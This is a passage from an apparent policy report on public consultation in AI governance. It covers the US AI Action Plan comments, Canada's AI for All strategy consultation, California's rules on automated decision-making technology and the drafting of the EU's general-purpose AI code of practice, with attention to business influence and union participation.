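Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI's submission proposed voluntary federal reviews of models in return for protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI also wanted copyright law to leave room for training. The plan granted neither request, but the White House moved closer to the first in 2026. In March it asked Congress to override state AI laws and leave the copyright question to the courts, as Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) describes. That summer it completed its unpublished framework for voluntary reviews. Nobody outside government can say whether the 2025 submission influenced either step.

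The plan promised a "worker-first AI agenda" of training, retraining and research on the labour market. Its section on workers assigns tasks to federal agencies, states and "workforce intermediaries" but doesn't mention unions. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called the plan a "massive giveaway to Big Tech" in an email to supporters. More than 90 organisations, including unions, launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before the official one appeared, according to the AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*.

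Some unions have since negotiated contracts with protections that the consultation did not give them. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that casino workers won contracts that require their employers to notify them before introducing new technology. But the head of the teachers' federation points out in the same article that only about 10 per cent of American workers have a union.

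### Canada's national sprint

Canada's consultation ran from 1 to 31 October 2025, and the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called it a "national sprint". ISED (2026), the federal innovation ministry, counted more than 11,300 participants and 64,600 answers to 26 questions, an average of fewer than six answers per participant.

An expert task force worked alongside the public survey. AI Governance Tracker describes it as 40 leaders from academia, industry, civil society and government, but Baker McKenzie's *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation* (2026) and Digital Journal's *Ottawa collected input on AI. Now what?* both put the number at 28 members, who together submitted 32 reports. A minister can more easily notice an expert's signed report than one of 11,300 survey responses, so the choice of experts mattered a good deal.

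In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa notes that the public got no extension to the month-long consultation and that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. A bank has staff who can answer 26 questions in October, while a volunteer-run tenants' group that meets monthly may not meet before the survey closes.

### The open letter and the People's Consultation

More than 160 organisations and experts objected to the whole consultation in an open letter. The Centre for Free Expression, one of the signatories, lists three demands: keep the consultation open until 2 February 2026, choose a more representative task force, and rewrite a survey the signatories considered deeply biased. The letter also raised labour exploitation, according to CADE's *Canadian Government’s AI consultation sparks strong ppposition from civil society groups*, but the task force demand did not specify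 seats for unions.

The signatories refused to validate the consultation but still submitted their letter to it. Citizen Lab (2025), a research group at the University of Toronto, quotes them calling the consultation a "facade for manufacturing consent". Submitting the letter was probably wiser than a strict boycott, since officials could have ignored people who stayed away and still reported a record turnout.

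In January 2026, critics of the Canadian government's AI consultation opened their own People's Consultation on AI. *Civil society launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), from the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA), invited views on "whether–and how" Canada should adopt AI. In the association's view, the official survey had given more weight to economic benefits than to harms. Canadian Lawyer's *People’s Consultation on AI offers alternative to 30-day public consultation* quotes a press release in which Rosel Kim of the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund and the technology lawyer Cynthia Khoo also spoke for the project.

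Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI launched as antidote to Canada’s 30-day rapid sprint* explains that people could send a basic submission, send a more technical one, or hold a small gathering in their community. The deadline was 15 March, about seven weeks after Citizen Lab's *People’s Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026) announced the opening. The organisers then sent all the submissions to the clerks of several parliamentary committees, the Treasury Board's AI team and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Neither those offices nor Solomon's ministry had a duty to reply. But the organisers gave members of Parliament a set of views that ministers had not selected or summarised, in time for the legislation that any strategy would need.

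### AI for All

Canada published its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. In *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), the Prime Minister of Canada promises new legislation, investments and programmes over five years. The government wants 250,000 new AI-related jobs in that time, basic AI training for all Canadians, and a rise in AI adoption from just over 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, according to the Toronto Telegraph's *Canada unveils national AI strategy*.

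Several of these themes appear in ISED's summary of the sprint, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), which lists AI literacy and Canadian-controlled infrastructure among the main concerns. It also lists risk-based regulation and liability laws, which the strategy addressed less fully. Ha (2026) made that criticism on the day the strategy was published, in *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details*. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) also found gaps on employment.

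Almost every government that writes an AI strategy favours literacy and infrastructure, so their presence in both documents does not prove that they came from the sprint. The influence of the People's Consultation is even harder to find. Its organisers had asked whether Canada should adopt AI at all, and a target of 60 per cent adoption presupposes that it should.

### When machines read the comments

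BCCLA also complained that AI, rather than public officials, was assessing the survey responses. ISED put the answers through a commercial survey tool that detects sentiment, keywords and topics. It then built its own system, using four language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to read the documents and identify common themes. BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes ISED as saying that human reviewers "validated and refined" the results. ISED also acknowledged taking some of the report's wording directly from the AI output.

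All four developers have a commercial interest in Canada's AI policy, which is a good reason to let outsiders check whether their models favoured them, though it is not evidence that the models did. *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, by the news site BetaKit, points out that outsiders could not check this from the report because it gave neither the prompts nor the number of people who held each view. BetaKit did its own count and found a divided public. The law professor Michael Geist had already called the official picture misleading in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026), which faulted the government for what it left out about the results.

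How many of the American comments count as substantive depends heavily on the sorting instructions. IFP classed over 90 per cent of individual submissions, more than 8,300, as non-substantive. Carvão and colleagues told their model to discard anything unserious, off-topic or too vague, and it discarded only 485 from the whole set. Nearly 8,000 comments, mostly about copyright, therefore counted as policy opinions in the Carvão analysis but as non-substantive in IFP's. Neither classification is necessarily wrong, because a comment such as "Do not let companies train on my drawings" takes a clear position on policy but contains no evidence or draft provision.

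Carvão and colleagues tested their method by comparing the labels that two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, gave to the same comments. The models agreed about 99 per cent of the time on the type of institution that wrote the comment, and about 85 per cent of the time on its general outlook on AI. At 85 per cent agreement, they would have disagreed on the outlook of about 1,400 of the 9,583 comments that the researchers kept. Agreement does not establish accuracy, since both models can mislabel a comment in the same way. The researchers then refined the prompt, used the cheaper model for the full set and corrected a few errors by hand.

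The published prompt offered the model six outlooks, from "Accelerationist" to "Safety Advocate", none of which describes someone who simply opposes AI. In 463 cases the model gave no valid second label. Most of these comments were hostile to AI, and some called for a halt to its development. An official who saw only the six totals would not know that these people had commented.

A better test would have people label a random sample of a few hundred comments without seeing the model's answers, and would report errors separately for unions, companies and individuals. There are so few union comments that the model could misread most of them and still have a very low overall error rate. Officials should also publish the comments, the prompt and the counts, and link each statement in a summary to the submissions behind it. OSTP published the comments, which made it possible to compare IFP's reading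 with the Harvard one.

Counting themes can also overlook points that only a few people raise. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of comments on US rules, found that the provisions people wrote about attracted a median of only two comments each, and that unions concentrated on safety and industry on economic matters. A summary of the most frequent themes would probably omit, for example, two letters explaining why one clause will not work in a hospital, even though they may be the most useful letters submitted.

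### When machines write them

Officials also cannot be sure who is writing. The US notice required every respondent to give a name, yet IFP found that around 40 per cent of individual submissions, or about 3,700 comments, were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. A pseudonym does not make a comment false, since an illustrator who works for studios that use AI may have a good reason to hide her name. But accepting such comments also allows one person to submit thousands that appear to come from different people.

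People can submit fake comments on a huge scale without a language model, as they did in 2017 when the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign for repeal funded by broadband companies accounted for about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not consented. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal submitted over 7.7 million under invented names.

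Those comments were easier to spot because they repeated the same wording, but a language model can word each comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. He submitted them to the federal website, where they made up more than half of the 1,810 comments. When he asked people to distinguish the generated comments from human ones, they did no better than chance. He then told the government what he had done. Models have improved greatly since, so officials are unlikely to catch such comments by their style.

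The Administrative Conference of the United States recommended in 2021 that agencies flag comments they have identified as computer-generated, and let people request the removal of comments that someone else filed in their name. Both measures take little effort, though the second helps only people who discover the misuse. Agencies could also verify every commenter's identity, but that would deter some honest people from commenting. For example, an engineer who wants to warn the government about her employer's AI model may write only if she can stay anonymous.

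The best defence may be to avoid treating comments as votes. *DOCKET* found many campaign comments in its data and cites earlier work suggesting that government systems can filter them. Those systems will have more trouble with a thousand differently worded letters, but an agency that must answer arguments needs to answer each one only once. Strategy consultations are more vulnerable because officials hold them partly to learn how many people care about each issue. Publishing the counts gives people a reason to inflate them, but withholding them, as ISED did, prevents anyone from checking the summary. Officials should probably publish the counts with a warning that respondents selected themselves, and measure public opinion with a proper survey.

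### What an invitation is worth without a reply

Both consultations rank second on the five-step scale from information to veto. In one respect they were better than the Commerce Department's process for its chip rules, because people could comment before officials had a text to defend. The governments also learned from the comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 potential US regulations of AI. Their findings complicate the view that comments merely let industry control what regulators know.

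*Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, found that individuals made up about 74 per cent of respondents in one country and 1.4 per cent, a single person, in another. It attributes the differences partly to how governments publicised and designed the consultations, and argues that policymakers are not really listening to citizens.

Officials can reply that a strategy binds nobody, and that people who dislike it can still object when a law or regulation follows. This is a fair point about Canada, where new legislation has to pass through Parliament. It is less convincing for the United States, because the three executive orders the President signed along with the Action Plan do bind federal agencies. Presidents need not take comments on such orders, so the February notice may have been the public's only formal chance to comment on the matters in them.

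Replying would also have taken less work than one might expect from the number of comments, because around 8,800 individuals wrote to OSTP about copyright. When the President announced the plan, he said that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation. Officials could have included that view in the plan with a paragraph of reasons, which would have given most commenters an answer they could dispute.

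## California's rules on automated decisions

California's rules on automated decisions cover software that businesses use for decisions such as hiring, dismissal and lending. They do not restrict who may use a frontier model, but they are worth following because the state agency that wrote them completed a full notice-and-comment process and published its drafts, the comments and its responses. No federal decision about frontier models has produced a comparable record.

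Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2020 by approving Proposition 24, which strengthened the California Consumer Privacy Act and required the agency to write rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The act protects workers as well as consumers. Bloomberg Law's *Unions Look to Sway California Privacy Agency on Worker AI Rules* (2024) describes it as the only comprehensive privacy law in the country that covers employees, which helps explain why unions took their concerns about workplace software to a privacy regulator.

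### From the first invitation to the final vote

The California Privacy Protection Agency invited written comments in February 2023, before formally proposing any rules, according to the timeline in its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. In May 2024 it held three public sessions on early drafts. It published the formal proposal on 22 November 2024, as part of a package that also covered cybersecurity audits and risk assessments.

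The agency extended the comment period from 45 days to 89, ending on 19 February 2025, because of the Los Angeles wildfires. It also held hearings in January and February. At the January hearing, staff promised to treat spoken and written comments equally (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) counts 630 comments in this round, totalling 1,664 pages.

The agency's board then had a contentious meeting on 4 April. One member, Alastair Mactaggart, had been a main backer of Proposition 24, but he argued that the draft went beyond the agency's authority. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) lists six topics that the board reopened, including the definition of ADMT. Governor Gavin Newsom and about two dozen legislators also made suggestions that spring. In an open letter on the website of the privacy group EPIC (2025), unions and civil-society groups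 asked the agency to finish its work "without interference and undue influence".

On 9 May the California Privacy Protection Agency published a revised draft and asked for comments only on the changes (*Notice of Modifications to Text of Proposed Regulations*, 2025). It allowed 24 days, nine more than the law required. The National Law Review reports that 70 commenters sent more than 575 pages, and that staff recommended no further changes. The board adopted the rules on 24 July by five votes to none, according to a later National Law Review (2025) article. The Office of Administrative Law, which reviews state regulations for legal authority and clarity, approved them on 22 September.

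The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), so it is too early to know how well that part protects anyone.

### The first draft and the final text

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered technology | Replaces or "substantially facilitates" a human decision | Replaces or "substantially replaces" it, without human involvement |
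| Notice to workers | Before use, and again after an adverse decision | Before use |
| Refusing an opt-out from automated hiring or work allocation | Employer must have evaluated the tool and adopted safeguards | Tool must work and not unlawfully discriminate, with no evaluation required |
| Automated allocation of work | Covers employees and independent contractors | Covers employees |
| Ten-year cost of the whole package | $9.725 billion | $4.835 billion |

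The change to the definition matters most because none of the ADMT rules apply to a tool that falls outside it. Suppose a warehouse company uses a program to score its staff, and a manager fires those with the lowest scores. The first draft would probably have covered the program. Under the final text, the program is not ADMT if the manager knows how to interpret the scores, reviews them along with other relevant information, and has the authority to decide otherwise.

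The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) attributes this change to comments that asked for a narrower definition, closer to those in other jurisdictions. The think tank FPF had asked the agency to clarify "substantially facilitate" and focus on the riskiest uses. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected in its first-round comment (CalChamber, 2025) that the draft exceeded the agency's authority and conflicted with the statute. CIPL (2025), a privacy think tank with corporate members, wrote in June that the agency had adopted many of its key suggestions.

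The effect of the comments themselves is harder to determine. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reports that the May revisions drew on both the comments and the board's April instructions. The Governor, the legislators and Mactaggart were also pressing for changes at about the same time as the business groups.

### What the worker groups asked for

Unions and their allies had been involved since at least February 2024, when they sent the agency a letter of principles. During the formal comment period, in a letter of 9 January 2025 published by the writers' union WGA (2025), they commended the agency for giving guidance on workers' data as well as consumers'. In February 2025, TechEquity (2025), a group that works on technology's effects on workers and renters, supported the draft's rights to transparency and recourse.

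In a 2 June letter on the website of EPIC (2025), 41 organisations, including the state labour federation, the nurses' and teachers' unions and the Teamsters, wrote that the agency had adopted none of their January recommendations. They wanted the rules to cover tools that influence a manager's decision as well as those that replace it. They also asked for notice whenever a system had contributed to a dismissal or pay cut, an opt-out that employers could not easily refuse, and risk assessments before employers start using a system.

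The coalition objected mainly that the new definition would in effect let employers exempt themselves. A company could decide privately that its managers were sufficiently involved, and it would then owe nobody a notice, so neither workers nor the agency would know there was a decision to challenge.

California's administrative procedure law required the California Privacy Protection Agency to respond to every relevant objection or recommendation, whereas federal agencies need only address significant comments. Its responses to the second round of comments fill 141 pages of *FSOR Appendix B*. The agency identifies commenters by number, but several of its summaries closely match the coalition's letter.

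On self-exemption, the agency replied that a business cannot "self-certify out of coverage" because misusing the definition would break the law. That is correct, but the reply doesn't explain how anyone would discover the violation. The agency can demand a company's risk assessment, which the rules require for some automated monitoring of workers even when the tool isn't ADMT. But it would first need a reason to ask, and the worker most likely to complain may not know the software exists.

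Some commenters warned that people tend to trust a computer's recommendation, and asked the agency to require that human reviewers have enough time to do the job. The agency did not change the text, but replied that analysing the output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". A worker could cite that reply in a complaint about a manager who approved 200 dismissals in an afternoon.

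### Notice and the right to opt out

The first draft would have required an employer to notify a worker after automated decision-making technology contributed to an adverse decision, such as a dismissal. The agency deleted this requirement to "simplify implementation" and told the coalition that workers would still get a notice before an employer used the technology on them. An employer may combine that earlier notice with the one it gives when it first collects a worker's personal information. A fast-food worker might therefore receive the notice with her hiring papers and not connect it with her dismissal three years later.

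One commenter welcomed the deletion, calling the second notice duplicative and complex. The agency denied that it was either. Its only reason for the deletion was to simplify compliance for businesses. It did not explain why this outweighed the value of telling people about a decision when they could use the information.

The change to the opt-out is less one-sided. Under the first draft, an employer that wanted to refuse opt-outs from automated hiring or work allocation had to evaluate its tool and adopt policies and training to ensure it worked and did not discriminate. The final text requires the tool to work and not to discriminate unlawfully, whatever the employer did beforehand. This is stricter in principle, because a careful but mistaken evaluation is no defence. The agency refused a business commenter's request to accept "reasonable steps" instead. But a worker or an inspector can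 check more easily whether an evaluation exists than whether a tool discriminates.

Workers also kept some protections that businesses wanted to remove. An employer that uses ADMT to dismiss workers must let them opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can reverse the decision. The agency rejected business commenters' request for a broader exemption covering promotion, demotion and dismissal. It also refused to exclude independent contractors from the rules entirely, although it stopped treating the assignment of their work as a significant decision. A contract delivery driver can therefore use the rules against an automated termination, but not against an algorithm that gives her fewer deliveries.

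Business groups still objected to the rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) argued in June that many of them exceeded the agency's powers, and the state chamber's statement on the July vote, CalChamber (2025), predicted significant harm to California's economy. Complaints from both sides are poor evidence that a rule is balanced, since each side has an interest in sounding dissatisfied. Comparing the drafts is more informative, and it shows that the main provisions for workers moved closer to what business wanted.

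### What the savings included

The agency's estimate of the package's direct costs over ten years fell by half, or $4.89 billion. Cybersecurity audits make up 71 per cent of the remaining cost, and the agency reduced its estimate for them partly by correcting its baseline. It decided that businesses should already be using a security framework under existing law, so it no longer counted some of that work as a cost of the new rules. The $4.89 billion is therefore not an estimate of what the protections that workers lost would have cost.

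The ADMT rules account for $448 million of the remaining cost, or 9 per cent. The agency expects them to apply to 5,233 firms, a tenth of the businesses under the privacy act. If those firms pay the whole amount, it will average about $86,000 each over ten years. The agency based the one-tenth estimate on its own "knowledge and expertise", so it is hard for outsiders to check.

The agency estimated $282 billion in benefits over ten years, all from cybercrime losses that businesses would avoid. It listed transparency and control over personal information among the benefits it could not quantify. A provision that helps a worker contest a mistaken dismissal therefore added to the estimated costs but not to the estimated benefits, so deleting it could only increase the estimated net benefit.

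### Whether California is typical

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, tested whether US agencies generally favour business commenters. They analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001, comparing whether commenters wanted more or less regulation with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final text. Business commenters had a measurable influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

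California's rules fit this pattern, but they also show a weakness in the method. Someone who compared only the comments with the two drafts would credit the business groups with changes that the Governor or a board member may have caused. A scale from less to more regulation might also count a deleted notice the same as a delayed deadline, though the notice matters far more to a dismissed worker. The 2006 study covered fairly routine rules from a handful of agencies, so its results may not hold for a rule that attracts a governor's attention.

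Much of the influence on a rule may come before the agency publishes a proposal for comment. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 federal standards for toxic air pollution and counted the contacts on file from before the Environmental Protection Agency published each proposal. Industry averaged 84 contacts per rule, and public-interest groups averaged 0.7. Industry also submitted about 81 per cent of the later comments, while public-interest groups commented on about half of the rules.

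Those counts measure access, not persuasion, and they omit conversations that officials did not record. Air-pollution standards may also be an extreme case, because regulators need data that only plant owners have. California's early stage was more open, with published comments in 2023 and public sessions in 2024. Worker groups took part well before the formal proposal, so absence from the early stage cannot explain why they lost. Most of their losses came between February and May 2025, after the first comment period had closed.

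Groups with less access sometimes try to make up for it with campaigns in which their supporters send identical or similar letters. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues (2020) studied more than 1,000 such campaigns across 22 rulemakings at the same federal environmental agency, and found the agency generally less responsive to them than to technical comments. The study covers only one agency, from 2012 to 2016, and it is hard to isolate a campaign's effect when its sponsor has also sent a detailed comment. A campaign may also be aimed more at legislators or the press than at the officials who read the letters.

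Officials can do little with a short letter of support except note it. In a January 2025 letter published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), one Californian urged the chair of the board to adopt the "common sense rules" and stand up to Big Tech. Opponents of a draft have good reason to explain their objections to each clause, but supporters may not think to defend a particular clause until the agency has deleted it.

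### Do businesses simply send better information?

A defender of the agency could accept all these findings but deny that they show bias. Businesses know how their systems work, what a new notice would cost and which words in a draft are ambiguous, and they can pay lawyers to propose alternatives. An official who has to write a workable rule should give more weight to a comment that proposes an amendment and estimates its cost than to one that only complains. On this account, businesses win more often because their comments are more useful. The studies of comments and contacts cannot rule this out because they did not compare equally informative comments from different kinds of groups.

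One exchange in California supports this account. Several commenters said that the phrase "includes profiling" in the revised definition of ADMT might suggest that all profiling was covered, even when it replaced no human decision, and they proposed replacement wording. The agency disagreed, replying that the text was clear, but then added almost exactly the words they had proposed. It classed the addition as non-substantial, so the change did not need another round of comments.

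The larger changes are harder to explain this way. The coalition also sent detailed recommendations, academic research and evidence from workers. When the agency deleted the requirement to give notice after an adverse decision, it cited no data showing that the notice would be expensive or useless. Its reason was simplicity for businesses, the same general reason it gave for many other deletions. How much inconvenience employers should accept so that workers can contest a dismissal is mainly a question of values, and technical expertise gives businesses no special authority to answer it.

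The rules were also supposed to address workers' lack of information. As the coalition pointed out, employers' systems are largely hidden from workers and policymakers, so a union may be unable to document an algorithm's mistakes until employers have to disclose that they use one. If an agency discounts the union's comment for lack of evidence, the secrecy makes a disclosure rule less likely. A rule on access to a frontier model would raise the same difficulty, because the developer would have most of the test results and a hospital could only describe what it needed the model for.

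The coalition had the right to comment and receive an answer, but it had no vote on the board. California has since reserved seats for labour on the body planning CalCompute, its proposed public computing cluster. The privacy agency has written that it may revisit the definition of ADMT in future rules. Workers who want the definition revisited will need evidence of what the narrower version misses, and the employers who benefit from that version do not have to provide it.

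## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

In California, outsiders commented on rules that agency staff had written. The European Union went further in 2024, appointing independent experts to write detailed rules for AI developers and inviting nearly a thousand participants to help them. The resulting code of practice was published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but EU law imposes the duties it describes on all of them.

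### What the AI Act requires and what the code adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers frontier models and all other general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers, the Act's term for companies that put these models on the European market, generally have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that such models in particular might cause. They must test these models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces the article that lists these duties.

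The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), lawmakers added general-purpose AI late in their negotiations and left the provisions on it vague. Technical standards would have taken too long to write, so the Act provided for a code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, organised the drafting.

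The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must prove its compliance another way. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, however, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

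The code can affect whether and when a developer releases a model, though it does not decide which hospital gets the model first. The first draft would have required developers to set out in advance the conditions under which they would not deploy a model, and to send the AI Office a safety report before putting a new model on the market.

### Three drafts in four months

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened a public consultation and invited people to apply to take part in the drafting. The consultation received about 430 responses, and nearly 1,000 participants attended the first online meeting on 30 September. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes them as model providers, firms that build on their models, industry organisations, civil society, copyright holders, academics and independent experts.

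The AI Office chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk identification, technical risk reduction, and governance within companies. After each draft, participants met the chairs online and sent written feedback, and the chairs then wrote the next version.

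| Version | Published | Written feedback due | Large-scale illegal discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | A systemic risk that signatories must assess |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Still a systemic risk that signatories must assess |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | Moved to a list of risks for possible consideration |
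| Final code | 10 July 2025 | No further round | Not on the fixed list, but signatories must look for other systemic risks |

Participants could see whether their comments had changed the text, but it was harder to find out why a comment had not. In the European Commission's *Second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs acknowledged that they had had little time since the last round of feedback and wrote that, where a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". A participant whose suggestion was missing could not tell whether the chairs had rejected it or had not yet addressed it. California's privacy agency, by contrast, had to answer every relevant objection in writing.

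The chairs wrote the final version in private. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the Commission published the code 102 days after the last written feedback was due. Outsiders could not formally comment on the final wording, whereas California's agency opened its late changes to a second round of comments.

### Workshops for developers only

Model providers also met the chairs in separate workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before there was a draft. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that because the code was mainly addressed to providers, they should be able to discuss it directly with the chairs. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who had said it. The AI Office promised high-level minutes to everyone taking part in the drafting.

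In April 2025 two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published an investigation based on insider interviews and confidential lobby papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that 15 US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the invitees to the provider workshops. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops, and the groups' sources said participants never received the minutes.

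Those organisations could attend large online meetings instead. They submitted questions in advance on a platform called Slido and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a rights group, said participants could react to other speakers only with emojis. On its page about the second draft, the European Commission says participants could give verbal feedback. Both accounts may be true, because people could apply for speaking slots. However, Corporate Europe Observatory found that the deadline to apply sometimes passed before the document was available. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to van der Geest, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

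In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) quotes a Commission spokesperson's reply that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of workshops for providers. The reason the Commission gave in October 2024 is a better defence. Developers know which tests are feasible, and a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society. None of this explains why the other participants could not read the minutes.

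Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Those stakeholders were more numerous, but about thirty companies talking directly to the chairs can explain a problem more fully than hundreds of organisations competing for ten questions.

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. According to the groups' sources, the consultants' work included reviewing or summarising written feedback. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. No decision on the complaint appears to be public. One consultancy, Wavestone, had received a partner award from Microsoft, and another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells generative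 AI services. These ties do not prove that anyone slanted a summary, but outsiders could check only if the AI Office published the feedback alongside the summaries. Canada's consultation, which used language models to sort the answers, had the same weakness.

### How discrimination became an optional risk

The first draft of the code listed six systemic risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over autonomous models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The second draft kept discrimination on the mandatory list but created a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration".

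In papers they sent to EU member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for discrimination to be moved to the weaker category of risks. The companies may have coordinated, as the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory concluded after obtaining the papers, or both may have copied a trade association's text. Writing to member states also gave them a way to influence the code outside the drafting process, because member states sit on the AI Board, which had to assess the finished code. The third draft, published in March 2025, made assessing the risk of discrimination optional.

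The chairs' reason for the change, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises it, was that people can use a general-purpose model in many ways its developer doesn't know about, so the companies that build products with it should be responsible for uses that infringe human rights. The Act's definition of systemic risk gives this argument some support, because it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and an old, small model can also discriminate when used in a hiring tool.

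But the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk may harm. If thousands of employers screen applicants with the same model, its bias can affect people across the labour market. A company that builds a hiring tool on the model may be unable to find the cause of the bias, because it has no access to the training data. Making that company solely responsible exempts the developer, which is better placed to fix the problem.

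Civil-society organisations protested, and eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern". The final code partly accommodated them. Its fixed list of risks still omits fundamental rights, but developers must also list other potentially systemic risks that their model could pose. Van der Geest had objected to the third draft because it let developers decide which risks were foreseeable. The final code still relies heavily on a developer's judgement, though the AI Office can now question that judgement.

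The companies probably helped to move discrimination off the mandatory list, since they asked for that change and got it in the next draft. It is less certain whether they persuaded the chairs, as it is in studies of business influence on US rules. There is even less evidence about the months before publication. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) criticised the Commission for giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Andrews) reports that after publication Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, said that providers had won important concessions.

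### What part unions had

The European Commission's (2024) call for participants did not list trade unions as a category. Some workers' organisations took part because their members own copyright. On 17 February 2025, fifteen bodies representing authors and performers wrote to two EU commissioners. The signatories included federations of journalists, actors and musicians, and UNI MEI, which represents media and entertainment unions.

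In the letter, published as the European Federation of Journalists' *AI Code of Practice* (2025), the signatories complained that the second draft had not taken their comments into account. They objected that the draft favoured robots.txt as a way for copyright holders to refuse the use of their work in AI training. Robots.txt is a file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should avoid, so it is of little help to an illustrator whose drawings appear on websites that other people control. The signatories also criticised the AI Office for not making clear who was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council, one of the fifteen, told the campaign groups that she wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

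The third draft gave the creative workers less than earlier versions, which had proposed copyright "due diligence" on datasets that developers obtained from others. It called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The final code has 40 measures, five of them on copyright, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025).

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents unions across the whole economy, seems to have concentrated on technical standards rather than the code. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covers the code's third draft in two paragraphs, while an ETUC representative co-chaired the group working to broaden participation in European AI standards. This was a sensible choice for an organisation with few specialists, because those standards deal with high-risk systems, including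 software for hiring and managing workers. But no union appears to have had a large part in the code's safety chapter, even though the first draft included protection for developers' employees who report dangers. None of the six systemic risks in that draft concerned jobs.

### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Apple and Hugging Face were invited to the provider workshops but are not on the list.

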